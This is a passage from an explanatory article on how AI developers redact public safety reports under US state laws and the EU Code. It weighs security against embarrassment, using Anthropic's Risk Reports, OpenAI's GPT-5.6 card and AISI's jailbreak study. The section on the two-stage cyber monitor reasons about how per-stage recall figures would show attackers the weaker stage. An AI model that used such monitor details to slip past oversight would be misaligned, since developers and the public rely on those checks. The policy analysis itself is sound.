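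Auditors could reduce this problem by listing every redaction in an annex, with a yes or no for whether they agreed with each one. The act lets developers impose confidentiality on auditors, so the contract would have to permit such a list.

Evaluators under the EU Code, by contrast, test the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, and they offer their three access levels as an interpretation. They also explain that evaluators who keep access to a version of a model after an update replaces it can repeat the company's tests and notice when the company has reported only its best runs.

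Cryptographic tools may eventually let outsiders check some claims without seeing the secret data behind them. One such tool, a zero-knowledge proof, might let a developer prove that a published failure rate came from a particular hidden test set. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them.

### Two developers' practice in 2026

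Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, has called for a public Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover how the company gathers evidence about dangerous capabilities, evaluates the risks and responds to them. Each report has a public and a private version, and Anthropic can remove material from the public one for reasons that include public safety. External reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic staff with ordinary clearance can read the full text.

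This is more than California requires, because a reviewer outside the company who has read nearly everything can compare the two versions and say whether the public report gives a fair picture. Readers should also find out who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer couldn't see, and whether the reviewer was free to object in public. The arrangement also increases the risk of a leak.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is likewise a shortened version of an internal report. OpenAI has shown some of its unpublished safety material to AISI and other selected third parties. This is substantial outside access, but it differs from letting one independent reviewer read the whole internal report.

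### The dispute over mandatory publication

Developers can reasonably object that the laws make their frameworks cover thresholds, mitigations, the protection of model weights and incident response, all of which a skilled attacker would like to know about. Companies that fight advertising fraud don't tell fraudsters how they caught them, and a monitor for dangerous chats is more like a fraud detector than a cipher. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, all three states also require it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Attackers could compare the old and new versions to find out what worried the company, much as they compare a program before and after a patch.

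This complaint is strongest for operational details and weak for the general descriptions that the laws require. For example, one of Anthropic's published thresholds is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Someone seeking help with a weapon learns nothing from this about which messages the filters block. If a change to a framework would reveal a weakness that hasn't been fixed, the developer can redact the sensitive part. The more serious worry is that ten reports that are harmless separately might together show how a monitoring system works. A developer should therefore compare each new report with its earlier ones before publishing it.

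Critics, by contrast, worry that developers can use a security exemption to hide a poor result. The developer initially decides what it needs to withhold, and neither California nor New York requires that an outsider see the missing text. In the earlier example of a success rate that rose to 30%, a developer might withhold the figure either to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

Employees are one check on redactions, because someone on the team that ran a test knows what was removed. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law. Illinois has similar protections, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York has none. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, which is hard to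 judge while nobody knows how strictly a court would interpret "necessary". California's law is less than a year old, and the other two states' redaction rules haven't taken effect.

### Telling security from embarrassment

A reader who can't see the missing text can still ask who would use it. A security redaction removes details that would change an attacker's chance of success, while a reputational one removes details that would change a customer's or regulator's opinion of the product. Many details would do both, but it is often clear which effect is larger. For example, a working jailbreak greatly helps an attacker but adds little to a customer's understanding once the failure rate is public. Customers learn a great deal from the failure rate itself, and attackers learn very little from it.

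It also matters whether an independent party has seen the full version and can say so. The EU Code has a good definition of independence, which requires that the party have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and be free to reach its own conclusions. An external consultant who needs the developer's next contract would have trouble meeting that definition.

The reason for removing a detail should state what kind of information it is, what kind of attacker could use it, and what that attacker could do with it. A reason that could justify removing any page of the report is too general to justify removing a particular detail.

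Finally, a redaction should end when the reason for it no longer applies, for instance once the developer has fixed the weakness. None of the state laws requires a developer to publish a redacted passage after the danger has passed. The end of the five-year retention period would be an obvious time to reconsider, before the developer deletes the original. Some material about weapons may never be safe to release, in which case the developer should say so and rely more on independent review.

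### Testing real omissions

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gave only the combined recall of its two-stage monitor, 81.6% for cyber, though it had reported the stages separately for ChatGPT agent.

The stages work in sequence, so the combined recall of 81.6% is the share of cases the first stage catches multiplied by the share of those that the second also catches. Each share must therefore be at least 81.6%. If the first stage catches 99%, the second must catch about 82.4% of those (0.816 ÷ 0.99), but the figures could equally be the other way round. Customers lose little by not knowing the separate figures, because the monitor misses 18.4% of these cases either way, but an attacker could use them to learn which stage is weaker. Security therefore seems a likelier reason for the omission than embarrassment, especially since OpenAI published the unflattering total.

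OpenAI's general explanation for leaving out the rest of the internal report is weaker. OpenAI gave "information potentially useful to attackers" only as an example of what it removed, so readers can't tell what else is missing or why. The explanation also has no point at which it would stop applying. OpenAI could improve it with almost no benefit to attackers. It could list the kinds of detail it removed, such as test cases and per-stage recall, name the outsiders who had read each kind, and promise to review the list when it retires the model.

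Three omissions discussed earlier show how differently the same questions can turn out.

| Withheld material | Help to an attacker | Loss to readers | Outside check | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's code for its automated jailbreak | Large, since rebuilding it takes skilled work | Small, since the paper explains the main idea | Both affected companies reproduced the attack | No clear date, since no single patch removes the weakness |
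| MLCommons' weapons results for each open-weight system | Modest, since attackers can test the models privately | Moderate, since buyers can't compare the systems | A member organisation reviewed how MLCommons had implemented the attacks | Not expected to end |
| DWP's bias results by group | Small | Large, since claimants couldn't tell whether their group was affected | Campaigners received only the redacted text | DWP published results by age and nationality in July 2025 |

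AISI has the best case for withholding details, partly because it tested how hard it was for engineers to rebuild the attack without them. DWP has the weakest case. The risk of fraud was real, but the department redacted the information that the people affected needed most, and later published some of the same kind of information. MLCommons falls between them. Its caution about weapons is understandable, but results that may stay secret permanently would be easier to accept if someone outside the consortium reviewed them.
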